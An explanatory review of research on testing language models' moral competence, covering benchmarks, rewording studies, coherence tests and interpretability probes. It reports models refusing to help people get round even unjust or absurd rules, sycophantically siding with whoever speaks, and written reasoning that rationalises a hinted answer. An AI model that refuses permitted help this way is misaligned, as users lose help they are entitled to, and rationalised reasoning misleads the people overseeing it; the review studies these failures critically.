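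Each dilemma has at least 20 criteria, with 23,018 in total. The experts weighted each criterion from −3, for something that would badly damage an answer, to +3, for something critically important. A response gets full marks if it meets every criterion with a positive weight and none with a negative weight. A language model marks the responses, mostly on the reasoning that models write before their final answers.

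In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Lazar reports that the best models scored around 60 to 70%. They did best at avoiding illegal or harmful advice, where each model satisfied between 72% and 86% of the criteria. They did worst at explaining how conflicting considerations fit together, where scores ranged from 27% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 65% for the largest Qwen3 model.

In several model families the smaller models scored higher than the largest. Chiu and colleagues suggest that small models have to write out steps that large ones can take without writing them down, so the marker has more to reward. If so, the score partly measures how much a model writes.

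Menghang Zhu and Seth Lazar think the marking criteria explain much of the models' low scores. Leading models had scored only 68% to 72% on open-ended analyses of moral cases. In Zhu and Lazar's *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, those models wrote marking criteria for the same cases, as the experts had, and covered 83% to 89% of the experts' considerations. The models could evidently state many considerations that they had left out of their analyses, and any analysis of reasonable length will leave some out.

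Zhu and Lazar also found fault with the experts' wording. Under the benchmark's instructions, a criterion should cover something most good answers would include, without favouring one line of argument. GPT-5.4 checked 11,450 criteria against this rule and proposed rewrites, which Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed. This changed 44% of the criteria. When Zhu and Lazar marked the models' answers again, the average for 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

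An experiment in the original study supports the suspicion of the low scores. Chiu and colleagues asked experts to write high-quality arguments of about 500 words on 30 of the dilemmas, and asked a second group to argue well for the opposite conclusions. The two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55 on the scoring formula, where 1 is perfect. So the criteria didn't noticeably favour either conclusion, but even the experts fell far short of full marks.

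The high scores have problems too. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, wrote criteria that covered 81.2% of the experts' content, though its open-ended analyses scored only 54.4%. After the rewriting, the small Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0 and GPT-5.4 89.9. Zhu and Lazar infer that even small models know most of what matters in these cases. They may be right, but Gemma's and GPT-5.4's scores are too close to show much about which model judges better. A long list of criteria can also cover nearly every relevant point even if the model that wrote it doesn't know which points should decide the case.

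The main question is whether the experts' stricter criteria were badly written or tested something worthwhile. Suppose a dying patient's family wants the doctor to lie about the prognosis. One criterion might require an answer to mention the patient's fear, while another might require it to mention the fear and explain how it bears on the decision to lie. Zhu and Lazar found that the experts often combined requirements like this, despite instructions to test one thing at a time. Splitting such a criterion makes marking cleaner, but keeping only the first half removes the test of whether the model has weighed the fear at all.

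Zhu and Lazar accept that their method doesn't fully test whether an answer's recommendation follows from the considerations it lists, but their results make it hard to use the original scores as evidence that models are bad at moral analysis.

### What to do next in a filmed scene

Even a cluttered written story contains only what its author chose to mention. *NoRA* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instead used video from cameras that people wore during ordinary activities, which puts a model closer to someone watching an event than to someone reading about it. The models saw still frames covering about five seconds and had to propose what the wearer should do next. For 190 clips, human annotators recorded the visible facts, the reasons those facts supply, and the actions those reasons support. A language model annotated another 1,230 clips.

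The main score combines three measures, each running from 0 to 1:

*R* = (*A* × *F* × *S*)^(1/3)

*A* measures how well the proposed actions match the annotators' list, *F* measures the same for the facts, and *S* measures whether the model connected the right facts and reasons to each action. Multiplying them means that strength in one area can't make up for failure in another. A model with 0.9 for actions, 0.9 for facts and 0.1 for support would score about 0.43, compared with a simple average of 0.63.

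GPT-5.2 scored highest of the 12 models tested, at 0.385. Models were usually better at identifying the visible facts than at finding the full range of reasonable actions. In one clip, the camera wearer holds out a shuttlecock to a nearby badminton player while others wait across the net. Qwen3-VL-8B proposed serving it over the net. This was the right general activity, but the model gave reasons about keeping a rally going and overlooked the handover.

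Li and colleagues warn against reading a score of 0.385 as a percentage of competence. Three people each suggested one action for 30 of the clips, and their suggestions matched the annotators' with an average score of 0.257. On the same measure, the 12 models averaged between 0.281 and 0.386 over all 190 clips. The comparison is loose, but people presumably know what to do in the situations shown, so their low score suggests that many sensible actions weren't on the annotators' list.

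Much of *NoRA* has little to do with right and wrong. For example, continuing to mow a strip of lawn is reasonable, but it isn't a moral duty. *NoRA* is therefore better evidence about whether models can identify which action is reasonable in a situation than about whether they would identify cruelty.

### Whether good answers are a facsimile

A model could do well on all these tests without being morally competent. Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and eight co-authors, including Joshua May, argue this in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), the paper that sets out the facsimile problem. Their argument relies on the distinction between moral performance and moral competence.

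Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A model is morally competent only if it gives appropriate answers on the basis of morally relevant considerations.
2. A model could also give appropriate answers by reproducing patterns from its training text, which includes many of the standard test questions and discussions of them.
3. Existing tests don't distinguish these two ways of succeeding.
4. So success on existing tests doesn't establish moral competence.

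An intuitionist could accept the first premise, since Prichard's onlooker meets it without going through any argument.

If a hospital wants a model to help allocate organs for transplant, good answers to 200 past cases mainly give it reason to expect good answers in similar cases. Haas and colleagues think evidence of competence would be the best reason to expect good answers at scale, including in untested cases. Studies have found that many people prefer a model's ethical reasoning to other people's, and even to that of the *New York Times* ethics column. According to UAB Reporter, May worries about this popularity and thinks researchers have been too quick to credit models with moral expertise because of it.

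The group proposes tests that a model should fail if it only imitates moral judgment. One uses a sperm donation within a family that makes a man both father and half-brother to the same child. Few people will have written about such a case, but it superficially resembles incest. If a model condemns it for reasons that apply only to ordinary incest, it is probably relying on the resemblance. Someone could still object to the donation for good reasons, so the test depends on the model's reasons as well as its verdict. The test will also become less useful as online discussion of the case enters training data.

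In another test, the examiner disputes the model's answer. A model gives weaker evidence of competence if it drops a correct answer under pressure, or finds the correct one only after the examiner supplies the evidence. The group also wants researchers to alter relevant and irrelevant details of a case and to repeat questions in different formats. Because moral norms vary, it suggests an international effort to write tests for particular cultures. This seems sensible, but it would leave open what to do when a culture's norms are unjust.

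Lazar is much more optimistic. Until about 2022, he thought it fanciful that any AI system would show moral competence, largely because systems then couldn't perceive what was morally relevant in a situation. He now thinks that current models "by all appearances" have the perceptual abilities earlier systems lacked, and that they probably reason about morality better than the median person. He recommends asking a leading model about any moral problem and comparing its answer with what most people would say.

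He uses "perceptual" to mean an ability to pick out the morally relevant facts. This is closer to Lyons's broad notion of intuition than to Audi's moral perception, which also requires felt experience.

Lazar accepts Haas and colleagues' first premise, or something close to it, since he defines competence as the ability to recognise, understand and act on reasons. He can also accept that a model could in principle fake this competence. They disagree about whether existing tests can tell a competent model from an imitation. Lazar thinks models already give good evidence that they recognise reasons when they answer unfamiliar problems sensibly and list the relevant features of a case despite distractions. Haas and colleagues think nobody has yet run the tests that would show this.

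Each side seems to be partly right. A model can't answer a newly written case by recalling a memorised answer to it, so a good answer rules out the crudest kind of facsimile. It doesn't rule out a model that has learned which considerations people usually mention in such cases. Zhu and Lazar concede that their results don't settle whether models reach their judgments for the right sort of reasons.

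Lazar's MINT Lab has also published a more pessimistic summary, the undated *Language Model Moral Competence*, which concludes that models have learned the outputs of moral reasoning without the processes that produce them in people. It relies heavily on the reversal in the second set of 12 stories. It also cites Nunes and colleagues, who found that GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 answered fairly consistently within each of two moral questionnaires. But the abstract values the models endorsed in one questionnaire explained only 1% to 10% of the variation in their judgments of concrete cases in the other, compared with 17% to 38% for people. We would expect this sort of gap if the models only imitated moral reasoning, though both models are now old.

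Lazar also limits his claim, since his evidence mostly concerns whether models can analyse reasons, and he treats acting on them as a separate ability. When his group asked models for help in getting round rules, some of which were unjust or absurd, OpenAI's models refused at almost the same high rate whether or not the rule deserved respect. He attributes this to how the company trains its models, not to an inability to understand the rules. If he is right, a model can correctly judge that a rule is absurd and still refuse to help someone get round it.

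### What agreement with people establishes

High agreement with people may show very little if most of the test cases have the same answer. *Language Model Moral Competence* describes a study by Sachdeva and van Nuenen, who gave seven models more than 10,000 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Llama 2 blamed the person asking in 79.2% of cases, while Claude Haiku cleared them in 86.9%. If the forum cleared 80% of the people who asked, a program that cleared everyone without reading the disputes would agree with it 80% of the time. A model has to agree more often than that before its agreement is evidence that it responds to the cases.

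If a model does better and is reason-tracking, it agrees with people because both respond to the morally relevant facts. Where they still disagree, either the model or the people could be mistaken, and we can't tell which from the agreement score.

If the model is opinion-tracking, the agreement score measures exactly what the model has learned to do. We can expect similar agreement on new cases of the same kind if we compare it with the same sort of people. But its verdicts are only as good as those people's, and very high agreement can even be a bad sign, as the farm-worker cases showed. If the people are right in 95% of cases and the model agrees with them in 99%, then with only two possible verdicts it must share at least four-fifths of their mistakes.

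Agreement is harder to interpret when people are divided. If 60 people in 100 would save the younger of two patients, a model that always predicts the majority's choice will save the younger patient every time. It will always agree with the majority, but with a randomly chosen person only 60% of the time. According to the lab's summary, Ahmad and Takemoto found something similar when they tested 52 models on dilemmas about self-driving cars. GPT-4 scored above 0.9 on preferences for which people scored about 0.6, on a scale where 1 means that the preference always decided the choice. A model could produce this pattern by tracking people's opinions, or by working out the right answer and sticking to it.

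The difficulty remains if we compare considerations instead of verdicts. Moral philosophers have published a lot about what matters in cases like those in *MoReBench*, so a model could predict what they would write about a new dilemma, just as Delphi predicted what crowdworkers would say about a bear. A model would not lose points for overlooking something that all the experts overlooked.

If the model is tracking cues, its agreement with people shows only that those cues usually accompanied the relevant facts in the cases tested. A system that relied entirely on cues could match Delphi's 92.8% agreement if the cues were misleading in 7.2% of cases. On another set of cases, where the cues were misleading half the time, it would agree with people only half the time.

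## Testing whether verdicts follow the morally relevant facts

We can catch a model that relies on cues by using a minimal pair, two versions of a case that differ in one controlled respect. The verdict should change if the difference removes what made the act wrong, and stay the same if the difference is irrelevant. This test doesn't require an answer key, but we still have to judge which differences matter, as with the farm workers' wages.

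### What each hypothesis predicts

Suppose a model says our student did wrong when he copied from notes hidden in his sleeve. The three hypotheses predict different things when the case changes:

| Change | Reason-tracking | Cue-tracking | Opinion-tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant detail changes: the student has another name | Still "wrong" | May change, if names are among the model's cues | Still "wrong", unless people's verdicts also depend on names |
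| A relevant fact changes: the exam is open-book | Changes to "fine" | Still "wrong", because the sleeve is still there | Changes to "fine", because people's verdicts would |
| Cue and fact come apart: he slides an inhaler out of his sleeve | "Fine" | "Wrong" | "Fine" |
| Common opinion is mistaken: an employer keeps a farm worker's wages, and most people see nothing wrong | "Wrong" | Depends on the wording | "Fine" |

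Any model will make some mistakes, so a single pair proves little. Suppose we write 20 pairs about exams. In each pair, both students slide a sheet out of a sleeve, but only one of the sheets breaks the rules, and the model has to say which student did wrong. We might expect a model that tracks reasons to be right 90% of the time, but we expect only 50% from a model that tracks cues, because the cue is the same for both students and the model has to guess.

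The model gets 16 right. Each correct answer is 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, times as likely under reason-tracking as under cue-tracking, and each mistake is 0.1/0.5, or 0.2, times as likely. Multiplying these together gives:

1.8¹⁶ × 0.2⁴ ≈ 19

The result favours reason-tracking by about 19 to 1. If we thought the two hypotheses equally likely beforehand, we should now be about 95% confident that the model tracks reasons. A score of 14 out of 20 would have favoured cue-tracking by about 4 to 1, even though it sounds good.

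Suppose we use 1,000 ordinary stories in which furtive glances always go with forbidden notes, and both hypotheses predict 95% correct. Each answer, right or wrong, is then as likely under one hypothesis as under the other, so even a perfect score doesn't change the odds between them.

The calculation assumes that the 20 results are independent, meaning that once we know which hypothesis is true, the result on one pair doesn't help us predict the next. Rewordings of the same story break this assumption. If the 20 pairs are five stories in four wordings each, and the model always treats the four wordings alike, then 16 correct pairs amount to four correct stories out of five. The ratio falls to 1.8⁴ × 0.2, or about 2 to 1, so a starting probability of 50% rises only to about 68%.

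This test also can't distinguish reason-tracking from opinion-tracking. Most people would notice which sheet broke the rules, so a model that predicted their verdicts well would also get about 90%. If we started by giving each of the three hypotheses a probability of one third, we would end with about 49% each for reason-tracking and opinion-tracking and 2.5% for cue-tracking. Most existing experiments test only whether verdicts follow facts or cues.

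### A study of 2,939 everyday disputes

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) collected 2,939 dilemmas from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They had one model rewrite each dilemma in 11 ways. Four others (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B, all now old) then said whether the fault lay with the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one. The researchers compared the resulting 129,156 verdicts with each model's usual verdict on the original post.

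Surface edits, which removed a sentence or changed or added a trivial detail (for example, that the weather was unusually warm), flipped 7.5% of verdicts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva attribute most of these flips to ordinary variation between runs, because when a model judged the same unaltered post three times, the three verdicts failed to match in 8.3% of cases on average. This comparison slightly understates the effect of the edits, because a mismatch among three verdicts is more likely than a single new verdict differing from the usual one. Variation between runs would probably flip only about 3% to 6% of verdicts. GPT-4.1 varied least, with mismatches on only 3.9% of posts, yet surface edits flipped 7.3% of its verdicts. The edits seem to have had a real but small effect.

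Changing the narration had a much larger effect, flipping 24.3% of verdicts. That figure averages two kinds of rewriting. Retelling the story in the third person, about "the main person", flipped 27.3% of verdicts, and keeping the first person but dropping the forum's jargon flipped 21.3%. In 37.9% of the dilemmas, verdicts stayed the same under surface edits but flipped when the narration changed.

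The researchers also added short remarks meant to sway the judge, which flipped 10.8% of verdicts. In one post, a man asks whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend for choosing caffeinated tea, which makes her anxious. Three of the four models blamed no one. When "I don't think I did anything wrong here" replaced his closing question, three of the four blamed him. His behaviour towards her was the same in both versions. The remark is a weak reason for a new verdict, though a reader might reasonably take it as a sign of how he treats her.

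Van Nuenen and Sachdeva then changed how they asked for the verdict. On 100 unaltered posts, asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the same instructions into the system message, where developers put standing instructions, changed 22.5%. In the full sample of 1,200 original and rewritten posts, any two of these structured ways of asking produced the same verdict only 67.6% of the time. Four models that reason at length before answering were similarly unstable, with 19.4% of their verdicts changing.

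The study's numbers don't quite support its conclusion that the way of asking matters more than anything in the story. The sample of 1,200 posts contained equal shares of the four verdicts, whereas 55.6% of verdicts in the whole collection blamed the other party. Those verdicts were by far the most stable, so the sample had a larger share of fragile cases than the collection. Asking for an explanation first may also give a model a chance to think, and a person who thinks before judging may properly reach a different verdict.

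Changes in verdict are harder to excuse when they come from moving the instructions, because the model gets no new evidence or extra time to think. Moving them changed 11% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's verdicts and 39% of GPT-4.1's, although GPT-4.1 was the most consistent of the four models when the researchers repeated a question. A user who asks twice in the same window and gets the same answer therefore learns very little about how firmly the facts support it.

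### Whether it matters who tells the story

The 24.3% is evidence of cue-tracking only if changing the narrator is morally irrelevant. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten posts and found that all of them preserved the central conflict. An insult also does not seem to become worse when a bystander, rather than the person who made it, describes it later.

But the models have only a report of the insult, and a man describing his own quarrel has more reason to leave things out than a bystander does. A reader could therefore reach a different conclusion about what probably happened, depending on who tells the story, without changing her mind about what matters morally. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva concede that their rewrites may alter how deliberate an act seems or how close the people are, and that this can be morally relevant. In one of their examples, "my ex" becomes "their partner", which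 could matter in a dispute over a gift.

This defence explains only part of the result. If the models had been discounting a self-serving narrator, a neutral retelling should have helped him. But verdicts blaming only the narrator and verdicts blaming only the other party both became less common, and the models more often blamed everyone or no one. Perhaps the neutral wording itself leads them to avoid taking sides.

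It also doesn't apply to the 21.3%, because there the narrator still tells his own story. But that rewrite has a different problem, because it changed the forum's question from whether the narrator was "the asshole" to "Am I at fault?" Someone who forgets a friend's birthday is at fault but may not be an asshole. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also describe their instructions to the models once as tailored to each format and once as identical throughout. If they tailored the instructions, those differences may have caused some of the flips.

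A cleaner experiment would tell the model in both versions that the account is complete and accurate, and would ask the same question. Changes in verdict beyond the model's ordinary variation would then be very hard to defend. Narration clearly has a large effect on these models, but we don't yet know how much of that effect is a mistake.

### Noise, rewording and missing labels

Newer models look better on a different test. Kilov and colleagues had eight models list the features of 1,000 cases, with and without distracting material. The distraction was an emotional story placed before the case, irrelevant details inside it, or an unrelated earlier conversation. The models listed much the same features either way, but the distractions often changed how many they listed, so the models hadn't simply ignored them.

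The researchers measured how similar the features were by using a program to convert each one into a vector of 4,096 numbers that represents its meaning, then comparing the vectors. A score of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. Answers given with and without distraction had an average similarity between 0.80 and 0.86. Answers to unrelated cases scored between 0.57 and 0.69, which the researchers used as the floor. A very small, older model scored close to that floor in several conditions, so the measure can detect failure.

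However, clearing that floor shows only that two answers about the same case are more alike than answers about different cases. Suppose a model lists five features of a medical case, and a distraction makes it drop the fact that the patient never consented. The other four could keep the score high, even though the missing one may decide the verdict. Kilov and colleagues also point out that a model could pass by giving the same generic list every time. They didn't ask for verdicts, so a model might list the right features but judge by something else.

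The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Adding irrelevant material made little difference in either. The large effects in the Reddit study came from retelling the whole story or changing how the question was asked, neither of which Kilov and colleagues tested.

Complete rewording still has large effects on some newer models when they have to act. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, put nine models in charge of simulated tasks, such as advising a confused elderly customer who had already turned down an upgrade because of its price. They wrote five paraphrases of each task at five levels of stakes, and ran each combination 100 times. In the worst case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted 99 percentage points more often under one paraphrase than under another with the same stakes. Eight of the nine models had at least one gap of more than 50 points.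 These are maximums, so typical gaps were smaller.

The same models usually responded sensibly to the stakes. As the price of the upgrade rose from a trivial fee to half the customer's monthly pension, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from recommending it 96% of the time to 2%. Libert and colleagues scored this kind of response by dividing the net change by the total movement, with a correction for chance. If a model's rate went 90%, 70%, 50%, 20%, 40%, its net change would be 50 points and its total movement 90, for a score of about 0.56 before the correction. Of the 27 combinations of model and task, 22 scored at least 0.9. A model that ignored the stakes would also get a perfect score, and some models did let the engineer at a chemical plant decide no matter how bad the spill was. Still, Claude Sonnet 4.6 shows that a model can depend heavily on both a relevant fact and the wording, so we should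 probably think of reason-tracking and cue-tracking as matters of degree.

Another experiment tested whether verdicts change when a familiar label is removed but the fact it describes stays the same. In *Moral Safety in LLMs*, Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026) gave 14 models 100 everyday dilemmas involving people of different races and genders. Sometimes the text stated these outright ("Hispanic woman"), and sometimes the model had to work them out from a logic puzzle. Without the label, models were 4.4 points more likely to switch to the option that was worse for the person described, while switches in the person's favour rose by only 0.9 points. Nearly all the models solved the puzzles, and the shift remained when the researchers counted only correct solutions.

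Shafiei and colleagues think developers have taught models to be careful when they see a demographic label, because fairness tests contain such labels. If so, the models' apparent fairness depends on that cue. Another possible explanation is that solving a puzzle disturbs the judgment that follows. The researchers reply that a general disturbance would have increased switches in both directions. That answers the objection if the disturbance is random, but not if it makes models harsher. The option that is worse for someone also isn't always the wrong one, since some of the people described had behaved badly. And GPT-4o and two other models shifted in the opposite direction from the average.

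### Changes that should matter

A model could pass every test of irrelevant changes by outputting "wrong" for every case. We also need to test whether its verdicts change when they should, and people disagree much more about which changes should alter a verdict than about which shouldn't.

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested 22 models on dilemmas in which someone could do good by breaking a moral rule. In one, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. The researchers altered such cases by spelling out the benefit of breaking the rule, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or replacing strangers with the decision-maker's family. Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that were strict to begin with shifted about as much as lenient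 ones.

A good judge might not shift at all. Adding that killing the leader would "prevent greater loss of life" only states what the story already implied. The victims suffer just as much whether or not the text mentions their "terrified screams", although a vivid description may help a reader take in a fact she had passed over. Many people think we owe more to our own families, but an impartial utilitarian would say that the hostages' lives count equally whoever they are. These shifts show that models respond to things that also move people, but we have to take a side in moral philosophy to call the response correct.

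Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the scenarios. Family ties had the largest effect on people, at 12.2 points. Spelling out the benefits had the smallest effect on people, at 8.3 points, but the largest on most of the models. Models that agreed with people about the original cases didn't reliably shift as people did when the cases changed. One small model agreed with people on only 35% of the original scenarios but matched their response to vivid suffering fairly well. Such comparisons are rough for any single model because there were only 20 scenarios. Still, agreement on a fixed set of cases is evidently a poor guide to whether a model and a person respond to the same features.

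Most people would agree that whether a rule is just matters when deciding whether to help someone get round it. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) had a model write 1,290 requests for help getting round a rule. Some of the rules were fair. Others were unjust or absurd, came from someone without authority, or allowed a justified exception, and the researchers screened out cases where a reasonable person might defend the rule. In one request, a journalist faced censorship by an authoritarian government. Together, 18 versions of current models gave usable help with 24.6% of the requests where the rule didn't deserve obedience and 4.2% of those where it did.

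Whether the rule was fair made a difference of about 20 points. Grok 4 helped most, with 58.0% of the requests about bad rules, but it also helped with 33.5% of those about fair ones. The 58.0% alone is therefore poor evidence that Grok 4 is the best judge of rules, since it mainly reflects a greater willingness to help. The GPT-5.4 models helped with between 7.7% and 10.8% of the requests about bad rules.

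A model may refuse because of a morally relevant fact that has nothing to do with the rule. Helping someone get around a bad rule can require knowledge that others could use to do harm, and a model can't check whether the user's story is true. The results partly fit this explanation. The gap in refusal rates between bad and fair rules was 33.3 points where helping needed no dangerous knowledge, compared with 9.2 where it did. But even in the safer cases, the models refused 59.6% of the requests about bad rules.

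A model can see that a rule is absurd and still refuse to help, so these refusals don't show that the models misjudged the rules. Pattison and colleagues found that the model discussed whether the rule deserved obedience in 57.5% of the responses about bad rules, though human reviewers thought the automatic marker overcounted these responses.

### Whether the answers fit together

Even if we can't agree on which changes matter, we can check whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. Suppose a model prefers a mild recession to a deep one, and the deep recession to some other misfortune. It should then prefer the mild recession to that misfortune, because otherwise its preferences would be circular.

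Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, turned this idea into a ladder test. Each of their 100 ladders has seven statements, from the least to the most desirable version of the same outcome. The model compares every rung with 30 fixed statements about other things, 20 times each. For each ladder and comparison statement, this gives seven win rates, which are the shares of the 20 trials in which the model chose the rung. The model passes if:

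*p*₁ ≤ *p*₂ ≤ … ≤ *p*₇

On average across 16 model versions, 59.5% of these curves passed. The models could order the rungs, since they picked the better of two 97.3% of the time in direct comparisons. Their choices became inconsistent when a comparison included something from outside the ladder. Letting a model reason first usually raised the pass rate, which went from 41.3% to 58.6% for GPT-5.4.

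A curve fails if its win rate drops even once, and one changed answer out of 20 lowers a win rate by five points. But a curve that stays at 40% on all seven rungs passes, because it never falls. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, at 80.1%, but only 58.0% of its curves showed a statistically reliable rise, the lowest share of all. Some of the curves that passed must therefore have been flat. A flat curve can be sensible, since no improvement in someone's finances has to outweigh a famine, but it is not evidence that the model responds to the improvements along the ladder.

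The ladder test also concerns which state of the world a model would prefer. Someone could have muddled preferences about recessions and still know that embezzling a client's money is wrong. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) tests verdicts more directly. It held the scenario and the ethical theory fixed and checked whether models applied the theory consistently to closely related cases. It found inconsistency in 78% of cases in its most extreme setting, though it used only a few scenarios.

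*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, October 2026) shows why training models until they pass such tests may not help. The study used a small version of Google's Gemma 4 and 156 dilemmas from classic novels. The model wrote several arguments about each dilemma, compared them in pairs for quality, and learned to write more like the winners. The idea was that learning to argue better might also improve the model's judgment.

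After training, the model became more consistent. Reversing the order of the two options flipped its verdict in 14.3% of difficult cases before training and 6.6% afterwards. Its answers also became blunter, with more "must" and "should". But it was about as sycophantic as before. When given each side of a quarrel in turn, it agreed with whoever was speaking in 44.0% of cases, compared with 45.3% before training. It accepted a user's slanted description of a situation slightly more often, and its accuracy at picking the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

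The researchers got even better consistency without training, by showing the original model four worked examples. Reordering the options then flipped only 2.1% of its verdicts and its sycophancy fell to 26.8%, but it accepted the user's slant on 29.0% of posts, up from 5.2%. These results come from one small model, and "accuracy" on the fables means agreement with the traditional moral. Still, the result makes sense, because a model can ignore the order of the options without understanding what they involve. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues conclude that a developer can improve this kind of consistency without improving the judgment it is supposed to indicate. If a company reports that its model now gives the same verdict regardless of the order of the options, we should ask how the model did on cases where the verdict should change.

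### People are unstable too

Irrelevant changes, such as the order in which stories are presented, also affect people's moral verdicts. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman studied this with stories about a runaway trolley that will kill five people. In one story, you can save them by diverting the trolley towards one person, and in another by pushing someone in front of it. People who judge the pushing first tend to judge diverting the trolley more harshly. In 2012, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that professional philosophers showed order effects about as large as other people's. The order of the stories also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

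In 2015 they tried to remove the effects. They made some philosophers wait and encouraged them to think about other ways of describing the case. They also looked separately at philosophers who said they were experts on these questions or had already held a settled opinion. Order effects were no smaller in any of these groups, and neither were framing effects, such as preferring a medical programme when it is described by how many people it will save rather than how many will die. So, at least for these cases, the experiments didn't find the stability that Rini hoped they might find in trained philosophers.

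Some order effects may be reasonable, because the story about pushing may draw a reader's attention to something she had overlooked in the story about diverting. But philosophers who already knew the stories well had little left to discover in them.

These findings undermine the argument that a model must only be matching patterns if its verdicts flip with the wording. Professional ethicists' verdicts can also flip with the wording, and hardly anyone concludes that ethicists only match patterns. We think they respond to reasons and that other things also influence them, and the same could be true of a model whose verdicts flip.

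The comparison doesn't show that models are as reliable as people. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's philosophers rated a few famous puzzles, while van Nuenen and Sachdeva's models assigned blame in thousands of quarrels, so we can't compare their rates of instability. We need studies that give people and models the same cases. Cheung and colleagues did this with realistic dilemmas and found that models preferred inaction to action more strongly than people did. Most of the models, unlike people, also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. Such a model might say no when asked whether a doctor should break a patient's confidence, and no again when asked whether she should keep it. The researchers traced both biases to the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. Those models are now old, and later training may have changed the biases.

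We could also draw the opposite lesson and trust people less. A philosopher who learns that her verdict on a trolley problem depends on which case she considered first has a reason to distrust that verdict (an undercutting defeater), and her training doesn't remove it. We have the same kind of reason to distrust a model's verdict if it changes when someone moves the instructions within the prompt.

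Even if people's and models' verdicts were equally unstable, the effects would differ. If a thousand people judge a case after reading different things that morning, many of their errors will cancel out, but a model that leans towards "no" will do so in every conversation. A model's instability is much easier to find, though, because we can give it one dilemma in 50 wordings, each in a fresh conversation, and see whether its verdict changes. A philosopher tested this way would remember her first answer.

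## Looking inside a model for what produces its verdict

We can reword a case to see whether a model's verdict changes, but this shows much less about how the model reached it. Two models could give matching verdicts on every exam story we have written, one because it responds to the rule against notes and the other because it responds to furtive glances. Anyone with a model's weights can look for this difference in the numbers the model computes on the way to its answer.

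### Reading, copying and adding activity

A model computes a list of numbers for each token at each layer, and these lists are its activity. In OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, each list contains 2,048 numbers. Some of the changes from one layer to the next come from attention heads, components that bring in information from earlier tokens.

A probe tests what information the activity contains. To build one, researchers collect the activity *h* for many stories about which they already know something, such as whether the exam was open-book. They then look for weights *w* and a constant *b* that make

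*w* · *h* + *b*

positive for the open-book stories and negative for the others. If the probe also sorts new stories correctly, the activity contains the information. The weights *w* pick out a direction in the space of possible activity, so researchers often speak of the "direction" for a property.

Patching tests what a component does. Researchers run the model on two versions of a case, copy one component's output from the first run into the second, and measure how much the answer changes. They can also remove a component, for example by replacing its output with its average output.

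Steering adds a direction *v* to the activity while the model is working:

new activity = *h* + α*v*

Here *v* might be the average activity for acceptable acts minus the average for unacceptable ones, and α sets how hard to push.

A probe can find information that the model never uses. Suppose a model's activity consisted of two numbers. The first is 1 if the exam is closed-book and −1 if it is open-book. The second is 1 if somebody slides something out of a sleeve and −1 if nobody does. The model outputs "wrong" whenever the second number is positive. A probe could read the exam rule, which should settle the verdict, perfectly from the first number, but copying that number from an open-book story into a closed-book one would leave the answer unchanged.

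Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, found something similar in real models. They gave three models multiple-choice questions in subjects such as science and algebra, with a hint that favoured one option. In two of the models, a probe identified the hinted option from the model's activity at the end of its written reasoning, with more than 86% accuracy. The probe did well even when the model had chosen a different option.

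Steering has the opposite weakness, since strong enough steering can change an answer through a process the model never otherwise uses. Patching or removing a component gives better evidence when the effect is compared with that of doing the same to randomly chosen components.

A moral-sounding label on part of a model also isn't evidence that the model uses that part to reach its verdict. In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) used software that writes a description of each neuron, a small unit within a layer. Of the neurons that the software singled out on 54 moral prompts, about 5% had descriptions related to ethics. They point out that this doesn't show that ethics plays a small part, because a model could compute moral verdicts with neurons that nobody would describe in moral terms. A neuron with an ethics-related description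 might also have no effect on the verdict, even if the software ranked it highly.

### Moral content, evaluation in general, or one word

*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) investigates what the supposedly moral parts of a model respond to. Given the text "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", a model may assign a higher probability to "justified" than to "wrong". An attention head that influences this choice could be responding to the moral content, to evaluation of any kind, or just to the word "morally".

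To separate these possibilities, the researchers wrote minimal pairs of short phrases, one better and one worse. In a moral pair, someone comforts or mocks a crying child. Other pairs involve a non-moral standard. A camper inspects the tent before a trip or forgets it, a guest greets the host or avoids him, a gardener trims the hedges or hacks them, and a writer verifies a surprising statistic or trusts it. In descriptive pairs nobody acts, as with a harvest after steady rain or after a drought.

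Five annotators rated 242 pairs without knowing which category each pair belonged to. The researchers kept the 227 pairs on which the annotators largely agreed, including 80 moral pairs and 107 that involved another standard. The moral pairs averaged 2.8 and the pairs about other standards averaged 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 3 for how far the difference was a moral matter.

The researchers then had 14 open models, of 1 to 14 billion parameters, complete the phrases with and without the cue word "morally". They scored each completion by adding the probabilities of 14 approving words and subtracting those of 14 disapproving words. A model's preference for comforting the child over mocking her was the difference between the two scores.

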